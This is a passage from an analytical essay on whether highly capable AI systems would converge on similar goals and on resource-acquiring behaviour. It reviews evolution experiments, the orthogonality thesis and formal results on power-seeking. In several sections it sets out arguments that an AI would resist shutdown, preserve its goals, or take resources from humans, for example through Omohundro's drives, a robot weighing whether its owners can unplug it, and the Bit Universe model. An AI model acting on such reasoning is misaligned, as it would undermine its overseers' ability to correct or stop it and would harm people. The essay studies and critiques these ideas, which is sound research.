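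Experiments partly support this. Yeast grown for long periods in continuous culture evolved to grow faster but produced less growth from the same amount of food, according to *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States*. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* reports that fast-growing and efficient yeast can coexist where the glucose supply varies with the seasons, but also that researchers have not found the trade-off in every case. One reason may be that only a small share of a cell's reactions make ATP, so a trade-off within one reaction need not affect the growth of the whole cell.

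For premise 2, this means competition does not necessarily reward getting the most from each unit of a resource. A machine has a reason to use electricity quickly if it shares the supply with rivals, but it can use electricity more efficiently if it has its own supply.

### Lenski's twelve populations

A defender of premise 3 could accept all of this and still argue that a given environment fixes the target. If so, identical populations kept in identical conditions should end up the same. In 1988 Richard Lenski began an experiment that comes close to testing this. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone and gave each its own flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day the laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory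 freezes samples, which it can later revive to compete against their own descendants. The experiment had reached 82,000 generations by November 2025, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

The twelve populations have changed in many of the same ways. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) report in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that all of them evolved much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Beneficial mutations occurred in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. Most populations reached very similar levels of fitness.

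But the populations have not become the same. Small differences in fitness have persisted, half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and many now contain two or more lineages that coexist stably. Their fitness also varies considerably on foods other than glucose. So the populations are most alike in growth on glucose, which selection favored, and were able to diverge in kinds of performance it did not favor.

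They have not reached a limit either. Their gains have slowed, but *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a curve with no upper bound fits the data better than an equally simple one that levels off. Even tens of thousands of generations in a flask with nearly constant conditions have not been enough to show how they would behave at the limit.

The largest difference concerns food. The growth medium contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, because it follows a 1950 recipe whose inventors needed the citrate for another purpose. *E. coli* ordinarily can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and for more than 30,000 generations none of the populations could. By generation 31,500, one could, and its numbers rose several-fold. The research team announced this in 2008, in a paper whose abstract appears in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*.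 Ten years later, after more than 65,000 generations, it was still the only one of the twelve populations that could feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen.

The team restarted evolution from frozen samples to test whether this was a rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time. They saw no citrate-users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them significantly more often. The team inferred that an earlier mutation, in place by generation 20,000, had made the change easier.

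Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the first citrate mutation into strains from different dates and competed each strain against an otherwise identical one without it. The mutation raised fitness by about 2 per cent in the strain where it originally arose and by perhaps 1 per cent in the 1988 ancestor. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 other strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 per cent. In the early years, therefore, a bacterium that began to use citrate would have lost to bacteria that were making bigger gains on glucose, and some of those gains then made citrate use harmful.

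Intense competition over a small resource delayed the bacteria's access to a far larger one by about fifteen years, which is evidence against the view that competition leads straight to expansion. However, the finding applies mainly to blind selection. A machine that redesigns itself might take a step worth only 1 per cent today because it foresees that the step would open up a new resource.

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, dispute that the change was special. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, with the first mutations appearing in as few as 12 generations and the refinements within 100. Several came from the same ancestral strain as Lenski's, and one of those arose in a medium equivalent to Lenski's. The main difference was that they left the bacteria for a week between transfers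 instead of a day. The glucose supported only about six generations of growth, so for most of the week a cell that could use citrate had food that the other cells could not use. They conclude that the rarity in Lenski's flasks was an artefact of the experimental conditions.

They are probably right that *E. coli* can make this change readily when it is advantageous, but that makes the outcome depend even more on what selection favors. One population in twelve made the change in decades, and altering the timetable was enough to make it happen dozens of times in a few months. Once bacteria could live on citrate, their later evolution was fairly repeatable. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* followed populations of citrate-users for another 2,500 generations and found that they acquired numerous mutations in parallel.

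Other experiments show a similar mixture. In *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, Regoes (2026) tracked four populations of a bacteria-infecting virus for 412 generations and found that whole genomes evolved in parallel, not just single mutations. In an earlier experiment with Lenski's bacteria, researchers took clones from all twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. The clones' fitness varied greatly at first but had largely converged after 1,000 generations on maltose.

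Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies and found that populations were most alike in overall fitness, less alike in particular traits, and least alike in their genes. They also found that selection has less power to make populations alike the longer they have been apart and the more their past environments differed. In nature, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both live by digging grubs out of dead wood. Woodpeckers use their beaks, while the aye-aye, which as a primate has no beak, uses an elongated finger. The freight system and the antibiotic system would have even less in common, since they share no ancestor and don't do the same job.

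### When better optimisers become more alike

Distantly related organisms can still converge. *Evolution*, an essay arguing that evolution is as predictable as other sciences, gives the example of bacteria and archaea, two ancient branches of single-celled life that independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Skill, like selection, can produce convergence. According to *Instrumental convergence*, two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak engines, whose individual quirks may lead them to different solutions. The page mentions this in passing and gives no data, but there is good reason to expect it.

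Let U(a) be the value of an action a, and U* the value of the best action available. An optimiser that never falls more than ε short of the best has to choose from the set

{a : U(a) ≥ U* − ε}.

As skill improves, ε shrinks, and the set can lose members but never gain any. While two weak optimisers may differ in almost any way, two perfect ones can differ only where several actions tie for best. If there is exactly one best action, both must take it, even if they have different designers and different internal workings and have never interacted.

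A defender of premise 3 can also point out that agents with different final goals sometimes face the same problem. The paperclip and diamond machines would probably transport energy similarly, perhaps through the superconducting cables that *Instrumental convergence* describes. Markets can also force a choice between designs. If every customer wants gravel moved, lorry B will win all the contracts, even if the owners of rival lorries prefer speed. Competition between copies is a stronger pressure still, because every variant's success depends on a single number, how many copies it leaves in the next round.

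The defender can also describe strategies more broadly. Lorries A, B and C differ in many ways, but all of them need roads and fuel. *Instrumental convergence* makes a similar point about strategies. A narrow one, such as mining with pickaxes, probably has some better alternative, but it is much harder to think of a better alternative to acquiring resources in general. Premise 3 might survive as the claim that efficient agents use broadly similar strategies that differ in detail. But the argument for that similarity would then rest on what the agents' goals require, not on efficiency alone.

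### Ants and open environments

Chess meets the conditions for convergence unusually well. All engines are trying to win under the same rules, and in many positions one move is clearly best. Players of noughts and crosses also share a goal and a set of rules, but only some positions have a single best move. If your opponent is about to complete a line and you can't win immediately, every perfect player would block the same square. On an empty board, all nine squares lead to a draw against perfect play, so perfect players may never converge on the same opening.

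Of these conditions, the laws of physics carry over best to the wider world. They are the same in Rotterdam and Nairobi, so two very capable systems that both need to send power over a long distance will probably use similar cables. Other constraints carry over only in part, because abundant sunlight, strict safety laws or a warehouse full of old equipment can each change which design is best. Systems in the wider world will not share an objective unless something imposes one, as the gravel customers did.

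Even systems with the same objective may not converge on one strategy, because the best action can depend on what the others do. For example, 100 equally skilled systems, each aiming only to earn as much as possible, might choose among three markets worth 600, 300 and 100 a day. The systems in each market share its value equally. If all 100 enter the largest, each earns 6, and the first to leave for the smallest earns 100. They stop moving when the markets have 60, 30 and 10 systems and each system earns 10. Better optimisers would reach this division sooner, and if the markets required different equipment, the systems would end up with different equipment.

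*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* answers this by treating intelligence as fitness across niches. A sufficiently intelligent system could serve all three markets and switch between them as prices changed, so one flexible design might replace three specialised ones. A commenter on the paper objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent because they fit their particular environments so well, even though biological evolution is slow. Software could copy itself using few resources and take useful mechanisms from its competitors far more reliably than DNA allows, so the commenter suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might defeat a few very clever ones.

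Which system is more efficient can depend on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a job pays 1 unit if the system gets it right. A small system is right 95 per cent of the time and spends 0.01 units on computing per job, while a large one is right 99.9 per cent of the time and spends 0.10. If a mistake costs only the lost payment, the small system nets 0.94 per job and the large one about 0.90. If each mistake costs a further 10 units, the small system nets 0.44 and the large one about 0.89. An economy with both kinds of job has room for both systems, and making the large one more accurate would not drive the small one out of jobs where a mistake costs only the payment.

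The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with humans to control the universe, and that if they were, humans could change the environment faster than ants could adapt. The second point has some force, since being well suited to a niche is no protection against someone who can destroy it. But people have long been able to destroy anthills, and ants are still everywhere, mostly because getting rid of them is more trouble than it is worth. With the first point, the author concedes much of the objection, because agents that aren't competing for the same things don't push each other to become alike. Intelligence would replace the ants' way of life only if some intelligent agent wanted what the ants are using enough to justify the effort of taking it.

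## Whether greater capability settles an agent's goals

Capable machines could still converge if intelligence determined their goals. They would then share a goal, and becoming more efficient would make them all better at pursuing it. The *orthogonality thesis* is the view that intelligence does not determine goals in this way. As Bostrom states it, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from picturing a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible agent.

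The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system wouldn't have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, Armstrong also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives a stronger version, in which wanting a result adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many while still meeting needs such as eating. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way. Some goals are impossible for anyone, such as making the number of apples on a table both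 even and odd. But if people could pursue a goal well for money, then under the strong version a machine could pursue it at least as well for its own sake. The machine would not need a blind spot that kept it from noticing the goal was pointless.

### Possible, easy and likely

Agents with strange goals might be possible but harder to build than other agents. They might also be both possible and easy to build, but unlikely to be built. Similarly, a typewriter can type any string of ten letters, and "qzxvkjwqpf" takes as many keystrokes as "strawberry", but people type "strawberry" far more often because it is a word they want to write.

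Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of capability and goals are possible. The strong version adds that these combinations would be easy to build, at least for someone who thoroughly understood how minds work. Neither version implies anything about which combinations are likely, though the name can mislead readers because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom doesn't think all goals are equally easy for real engineers to build into a machine. He expects a machine that counts grains of sand to be easier to build than one with human-like values.

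*Instrumental convergence* treats likelihood as a separate claim. It says that current methods can in practice produce AI systems with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. That may be true, but the evidence for it has to come from how training works, not from the size of the space of possible minds.

Someone who argues that advanced AI systems will converge on similar means can accept all three claims, since agents with different goals might still use similar methods. Someone who argues that they will converge on similar ends has to deny that agents with varied goals are likely to appear and last, but can accept that such agents are possible and even easy to build. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues for convergence of ends in this way, so the essay and Bostrom's thesis could both be true. Only someone who holds that *every*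 sufficiently intelligent machine must want growth, whoever builds it, has to deny that agents with varied goals are possible, and a single counterexample would refute that view.

Armstrong separates *incompleteness*, the claim that people could never build a superintelligence with certain large categories of goals, from *convergence*, the claim that every superintelligence they built would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness does not imply convergence, because ruling out some goals could still leave many others.

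### Pointing a planner at a new goal

The main argument for the thesis is that beliefs and desires play different roles in choosing an action. If the freight system predicts that a lorry will arrive at six and a train at nine, it has no reason to choose either unless it also ranks early arrival above late. In the formula for expected utility, the probabilities represent the predictions and the utility function represents the ranking, so a programmer could replace the utility function and keep the probabilities. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. Arbital's entry applies a similar distinction to machines. A machine can predict how many paperclips a plan would produce, which is a question of fact, without any view on whether paperclips matter.

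Some philosophers disagree with Hume and think that anyone who fully understood what is right would be moved to do it. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack that understanding, or have another desire strong enough to override the motivation it produces. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Monday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he prefers.

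Armstrong uses the division of labour to describe a superintelligence built from two parts. One is an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. The other is a machine of ordinary ability that has some goal G. The machine asks the oracle what each available action would lead to and picks the one that best serves G, so the pair acts as a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis would have to explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why it would stop working for machines with certain goals. A weakness of this construction is that the machine might never think of the best action to ask about, so the oracle would have to suggest plans as well as judge them. Armstrong does argue that a superintelligence must have such general planning skills, and that it would be odd if they worked only for particular goals.

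He also says that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources, would be a better term. He keeps the familiar words because they are well established, but uses them to mean efficiency. He does this because the wording affects how plausible convergence sounds. It sounds reasonable, he says, that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

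Changing the wording can't prove the thesis, and a critic could object that Armstrong's term leaves out wisdom from the start. But as Arbital's entry points out, defining intelligence to exclude paperclip machines would not make them less powerful. The choice of word also matters more here than in most debates about machine morality, because the argument for convergence starts from efficiency. Its defenders can't rely at the last step on an idea of intelligence that includes other qualities unless they show that efficiency also brings those qualities.

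Armstrong also argues that if a machine's goal were going to change as it became more capable, its builders would have every reason to prevent the change. Convergence would therefore require all such attempts to fail, even those by builders who saw the change coming. He also questions why goals would converge if builders did lose control of them, since bugs and accidents seem more likely to make them differ. Armstrong accepts that his arguments do not prove the thesis for the machines people could actually build, but he thinks they make it more likely.

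The strong version is more doubtful. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky suggests counting the thesis as true if a paperclip machine could think at least 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that 99 per cent confidence in this is far too high. A large system might need constant effort to stop its internal processes from spreading themselves instead of serving its goal, and a complicated goal might take more work to communicate to every part of the system than a simple one.

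Christiano also estimates how much a small handicap would matter. Suppose two rival projects vary in productivity by chance, typically by a factor of about two, and the more productive one wins. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time. The handicap matters more if there are many rivals, or if the contest lasts long enough for luck to even out.

### Milk, heat and paperclips

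To see how much a goal can change while the planner stays the same, suppose one planner controls a household robot. It lists possible plans, predicts what each would lead to, scores the results and carries out the plan with the highest score. The owner can change only the scoring rule, and tries three:

- deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible;
- keep one room at 20 degrees;
- make as many paperclips as possible.

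Each time, the planner can take a ten-day detour to build a factory. The robot can do nothing else during those ten days, but afterwards the factory will make whatever equipment it needs. With plausible numbers, and a year to run for the second and third goals, the results are:

| Goal | Start at once | Build the factory first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | Arrives in 40 minutes | Arrives in 10 days and 10 minutes | Start at once |
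| Room at 20 degrees | 2 hours at the wrong temperature | 240 hours at the wrong temperature | Start at once |
| Paperclips | 365,000 | 355 million | Build the factory |

The paperclip planner can make 1,000 paperclips a day by hand, or a million a day after spending ten days building a factory. Building the factory first produces more paperclips if the planner has more than about ten days and 15 minutes to work. Better equipment can save the milk planner at most 40 minutes, so no factory could make up for a ten-day delay.

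The room planner refuses for a different reason. Its heater already works except during power cuts, which total about 2 hours a year. If the planner left the heater unattended for ten days, it would lose 240 hours, and even a perfect replacement would take 120 years to make up the loss. The planner has the same knowledge of factories in all three cases.

The milk example comes from *Instrumental Divergence*, where Gallow uses it to distinguish what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth to him. Gallow also proves that if two options have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. So whatever an agent is offered, whether a factory or anything else, some goals would lead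 it to decline.

This does not refute instrumental convergence, which is a claim about a wide range of goals, not all of them. An agent with several goals may also decline a resource that would serve one of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who could use money but would not rob a bank.

Agents that want the same thing can also choose differently because they value the future differently. An agent *discounts* the future if it gives later results less weight than the same results now. At 10 per cent a year, a paperclip next year is worth 1/1.1 of a paperclip today. A machine that discounts at this rate would take 100 paperclips now over 105 in a year, because the 105 are worth only about 95.5 to it. A machine that doesn't discount would wait for the 105, and if it could keep reinvesting at 5 per cent, it would have about 1,147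 after fifty years. Both machines make the same predictions and do the sums correctly, so more intelligence would not lead them to the same choice.

But discounting rules out only slow growth. The impatient machine would wait for 111 paperclips, and it would build the factory, which makes back the resources used to build it within days. Bostrom explains in a footnote that discounting also doesn't make an agent stop expanding at some future date. A project far in the future has very little value today, but the resources it uses are discounted by the same factor. If using 10 units of resources brings back 50 ten years later, the 50 are worth about 19 when the 10 are used, so the project is worthwhile whether it starts today or in a million years. If the 50 take twenty years to arrive, they are worth about 7, and the agent would reject the project whatever its start date.

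### More resources as insurance

A limited goal doesn't always mean limited behaviour. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it might use more resources to check again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but even a tiny gain is a reason to continue if the machine gives up nothing it cares about by checking. Similarly, a machine that cared only about one small region of space might gather resources from far outside it to build stronger defences.

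The milk planner could behave like this too. It would deliver the milk first, but might then build the factory to make instruments for testing whether the bottle contained milk. If the bottle contained cream, the planner could still go back to the shop. So "as soon as possible" delays the factory but doesn't rule it out.

A strict deadline does more to limit an agent's plans. If the goal is to deliver the milk within the next hour, nothing the planner does after that hour can change whether it succeeded, so it gains nothing by checking afterward. But a deadline rules out only what the planner can't do in time. A machine that could build a factory in ten minutes might still build one before leaving for the shop.

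Insurance also stops being worthwhile when getting it risks a greater loss than it prevents. Suppose the robot can now build the factory without neglecting the heater, which removes the 240-hour loss. The factory can then save the room planner at most 2 hours a year. If building it carries a 1 per cent chance that the owners will object and unplug the robot, leaving the room cold for a year, the expected loss is about 88 hours, so the planner should leave the garden alone. This protection weakens as the robot becomes more powerful, because the risk disappears once its owners can't unplug it. A second final goal, such as keeping the garden as it is, would give even a robot that nobody could stop a reason not to build the factory.

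Another way to limit a goal is to make the agent *satisfice*, or accept any result that is good enough. The room planner might accept any plan that keeps the temperature right for 99 per cent of the year. The old heater manages about 99.98 per cent, so the planner doesn't need to build a factory. But if it could build one without neglecting the heater, both plans would be good enough, and the rule would allow either. The builder would have to add a tie-breaker, such as preferring the plan that uses fewer resources.

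### Values that change with understanding

So far, the owner has been able to change the planner's goal without affecting what it knows. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that goals and knowledge can be separated so cleanly in advanced agents. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor argues that some of an agent's values change as its understanding grows, but that different agents' values need not end up the same. The path of such an agent on Bostrom's graph would be *oblique*.

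The goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees shows how this could happen. At first the planner knows only the thermometer by the door, and "20 degrees" means the reading on that thermometer. Later it learns that temperature depends on the motion of molecules, and that the air near the ceiling is three degrees warmer than the air near the floor. It could now control the thermometer reading, the average temperature of all the air, or the temperature where people sit. These require different actions, and the original goal doesn't specify which to control. Taylor argues that agents usually express their goals in terms of an *ontology*, a scheme of what exists, and that more intelligent agents revise theirs. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into a new ontology.

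It can also be unclear which parts of an agent are its values. One person thinks there is a one-in-three chance of rain and minds getting wet by 10 units. Another thinks the chance is one in two and minds by 5. Both mind carrying an umbrella on a dry day by 4. The first compares 10 × 1/3 with 4 × 2/3, and the second compares 5 × 1/2 with 4 × 1/2. In both cases the risk of getting wet outweighs the nuisance by 5 to 4, so both take the umbrella. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell whether they differed in beliefs, in values, or not at all. Taylor infers that if learning changes beliefs, one should not expect it to leave values unchanged.

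A further argument uses *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. As the algorithm runs, proofs settle some of these probabilities at 0 or 1. For statements that no proof can settle, the final probabilities may differ depending on how the algorithm started. These statements look a little like values, since more thinking doesn't force agreement on them. But it is hard to tell in advance which statements they are, and even their probabilities change as the algorithm makes them consistent with one another. Taylor sees no clean way to divide such a system into a part that learning corrects and a part that it doesn't change.

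A defender of the strong version could reply that someone the aliens paid to keep the room at 20 degrees would also have to work out which temperature counted, so the difficulty comes from the goal itself and not from wanting it for its own sake. Taylor largely accepts the alien argument, but points out that it replaces a value with a belief about what the aliens will pay for, and that belief would also change with intelligence. A practical difference is that the paid worker could ask the aliens what they meant, while a planner that wants the result for its own sake may have nobody to ask. The problem is less serious for some goals. For example, a machine that calculates the digits of pi can learn a great deal of physics without having to reconsider what a digit is.

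If Taylor is right, an owner can't assume that a goal will mean the same thing to a much more intelligent planner, and the strong version fails. But intelligent planners might still disagree with each other. Two copies of the room planner could learn the same physics and settle on different readings of their goal, with one heating the air around the sofa and the other guarding the thermometer by the door. They would then be less alike than when they knew nothing about molecules. Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values lie only about 3 degrees from full convergence, but adds that it is unclear what question this number is the answer to.

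*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts the obliqueness thesis but, following Land, also argues that the changes lead towards ever more intelligence. Taylor's arguments do not show that the changes go in that direction. Learning how heat moves gives the room planner new ways to interpret "20 degrees", but no reason to prefer the interpretation that needs the most computing power.

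## Whether most goals call for acquiring resources

Even if a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its final goal, the freight system and the antibiotic system could behave alike, because more processors, electricity and money would help with either job. This is the usual argument for premise 4, that the behaviour of very capable machines is expansive. Researchers first made the argument informally and have since tried to turn it into theorems. Each theorem depends on assumptions about what agents care about or which choices they face, and most of the dispute is over whether those assumptions fit real machines.

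### The informal case

Omohundro compares a rational self-improving system to a device that turns matter, energy, space and time into whatever its utility function values, such as money, world peace or won chess games. More resources allow more output, so nearly every such system has an *acquisition drive*, a tendency to seek more resources. It also has a *self-preservation drive*, because it cannot pursue its goal once someone switches it off. A chess program could therefore try to prevent its own shutdown even if its programmer never thought about survival.

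Omohundro even says that such a system gives the lowest possible utility to futures in which it dies, but that can't be right in general. If the Rotterdam company replaces its freight system with a faster one that has the same goal, more freight will arrive, so the replacement serves the old system's goal. Bostrom allows for this by arguing that an agent has a reason to survive if its goal extends into the future and the agent could still help achieve it. But software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

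Bostrom argues from instrumental convergence that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because these serve a wide range of final goals. His list includes survival, acquiring resources, keeping final goals unchanged, better reasoning and better technology. People often acquire things for status, but Bostrom argues that a machine without that motive could still have reason to acquire more resources than it needs to run, because advanced technology could turn plain matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. Such technology would also make further resources much easier to collect.

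Both authors limit their claims. Omohundro's drives apply only to systems whose goals benefit from more resources, and designers can build limits on resource use into a goal, though he expects some pressure to exceed them. Systems also need not acquire resources by conquest. A weak system could scramble its stored energy and destroy the key if a stronger one attacked, which would give the stronger system a reason to trade instead.

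Bostrom accepts that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to collect them or make them useful. The same may be true of an agent with equally powerful rivals, and an agent that starts late may find that others have taken everything within reach. An agent can even do better with less, as in Bostrom's example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

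Bostrom claims that acquiring resources would help achieve "a wide range" of goals, but he doesn't specify how wide. Listing examples can't show whether most goals call for acquiring resources, because Gallow proved that infinitely many possible goals favour each side of a choice.

### Taking from places an agent doesn't care about

One might hope that a machine with no interest in people would leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model in which it often would not. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent takes an action in every region, and some actions need resources while others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of separate amounts for the final states of the regions:

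U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if the region adds the same amount to the agent's utility whatever state the region ends in. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces more. Building a solar panel is one if the panel generates more energy than it took to build. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

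"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a "Bit Universe" to show why an agent might take resources from regions it doesn't care about. Each region is a row of digits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose region A contains 0000 and region H, where people live, contains 1010. If the agent cares only about A and uses only A's digits, the best it can do is burn two of them to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four digits in H instead, it can turn A into 1111, so it destroys H even though it has nothing against the people there.

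Caring about H might not protect it. If the agent values a 1 in H twice as much as a 1 in A, it will turn H into 1111, even if people wanted 1010. If its preference about H is weak, it may still burn H. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of H is worth at most 10 units of utility to the agent. If H's resources would improve the other regions by more than 10 units, the agent takes them under every optimal strategy.

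The model assumes that the agent finds the best strategy without effort and that extra resources never harm it. It matters just as much that the agent can act everywhere at once, so working in one region never takes time away from another, and that only the final state counts, so delay does no harm. The theorem does not apply to the milk planner, which did not build a factory because it could do only one thing at a time and delay counted against it. The model also leaves out any objection to how an agent gets its resources, such as an objection to theft.

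These assumptions fit a powerful machine with a long project much better than they fit a robot on an errand. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a good case that abundant resources elsewhere wouldn't be enough to make such a machine ignore humanity, because it could take Earth's resources as well. Anyone who claims it would leave them alone has to show that taking them would use more resources than it brought in. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living things store roughly another 100 million joules per square metre. They expect the machine to trade with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

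That comparison depends on how well people could resist. The model treats other agents as part of the environment and assumes the machine can already predict their responses, so it can't show when a machine would be strong enough to prefer force.

### Counting the goals that favour a choice

Another approach is to ask what share of possible goals would favour a given choice. Suppose a machine has to go through one of two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, while the right door leads to a further choice among B, C and D. To represent complete ignorance of the machine's goal, draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of being the best, and the right door is the better choice unless the best is A:

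P(right door is better) = 3/4.

With *n* outcomes behind the right door, the probability is n/(n + 1), so 99 outcomes would make it 99 per cent.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves more general results of this kind, which don't require the utilities to be independent. Suppose any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, are assigned to the four outcomes in every possible order. The 10 lands on A in only 6 of the 24 orders, so the right door is better in the other 18. In the paper, a statement is true for "most" reward functions if, whichever function one starts with, it is true for at least as many of these reorderings as its opposite.

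Their theorems are about *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ runs from 0 for an agent that cares only about the present to 1 for one that doesn't discount. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If utilities in the door example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best outcome behind the left door is worth 0.5 on average, and the best behind the right door is worth 0.75.

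Shutdown resembles the left door, because a machine that stays switched off has only one future. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues show that avoiding the ghost is best for most reward functions if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

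A completely impatient agent (γ = 0) considers only the reward in the next state, so later options make no difference to it. Even a patient agent may do better with fewer options. Suppose a long road leads to three towns, and a short road leads to only two of them. A traveller who is equally likely to prefer any of the three should take the short road two times in three. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same proportions to show that their theorems are not true merely by definition.

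"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves theorems about keeping options open. It only conjectures that patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. The paper notes that real learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards, so its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Three biases in random desires

Gallow starts from similar assumptions but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires give every possible world a random value. The values are independent of one another, their average is the same for every world, and values above and below that average are equally likely. If this agent makes a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if the choice is whether to buy more processors. Gallow finds three biases,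 which appear only if there are more than two actions or if further choices follow.

The first bias is towards actions that *leave less to chance*. The expected utility of an uncertain action is an average of many random values, so it usually falls near the middle, while the value of a certain result could be very high or very low. Suppose the values follow a bell curve, one action has a certain result, and two others each have a hundred equally likely results. The certain action will be the best of the three nearly half the time, and each of the others will be best about a quarter of the time. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or inventing technology generally leaves less to chance. New technology may well make the future harder to predict.

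The second bias is towards *preserving desires*. Suppose the agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Getting *a* may not be worth the same to it under the new desires, so there are three possible results: *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. Keeping its desires lets the agent pick the better of the first two. If the values of the three results are independent and come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, at least in simple cases.

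The third bias is towards *having more choices later*, as in the example of the two doors. Gallow imagines a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. The agent will probably turn down the first prize, because its favorite is probably among the later ones.

Gallow argues that an agent with random desires will not necessarily try to survive and collect resources. In one example, the agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the agent is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also notes that removing humans could leave an agent with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

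The roulette example works only because the safe option ends the game. Elsewhere, staying alive usually leads to more choices, and so does having money, so the third bias would often favour survival and resources. Gallow accepts that the bias may overlap with those aims in particular decisions, but does not assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so these results can't establish how often it does.

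Another weakness is that Gallow treats the values of different worlds as unrelated. Under that assumption, we could not infer how much an agent values discovering a drug with eleven processors from how much it values discovering the same drug with ten. A system built to find antibiotics would presumably value the two almost equally. An agent that cares about only a few features of the world has no objection to most ways of achieving them, which makes general-purpose tools more attractive. But Gallow is right that nobody can derive from rationality alone that machines will have such goals.

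### Power that nearly every agent would want

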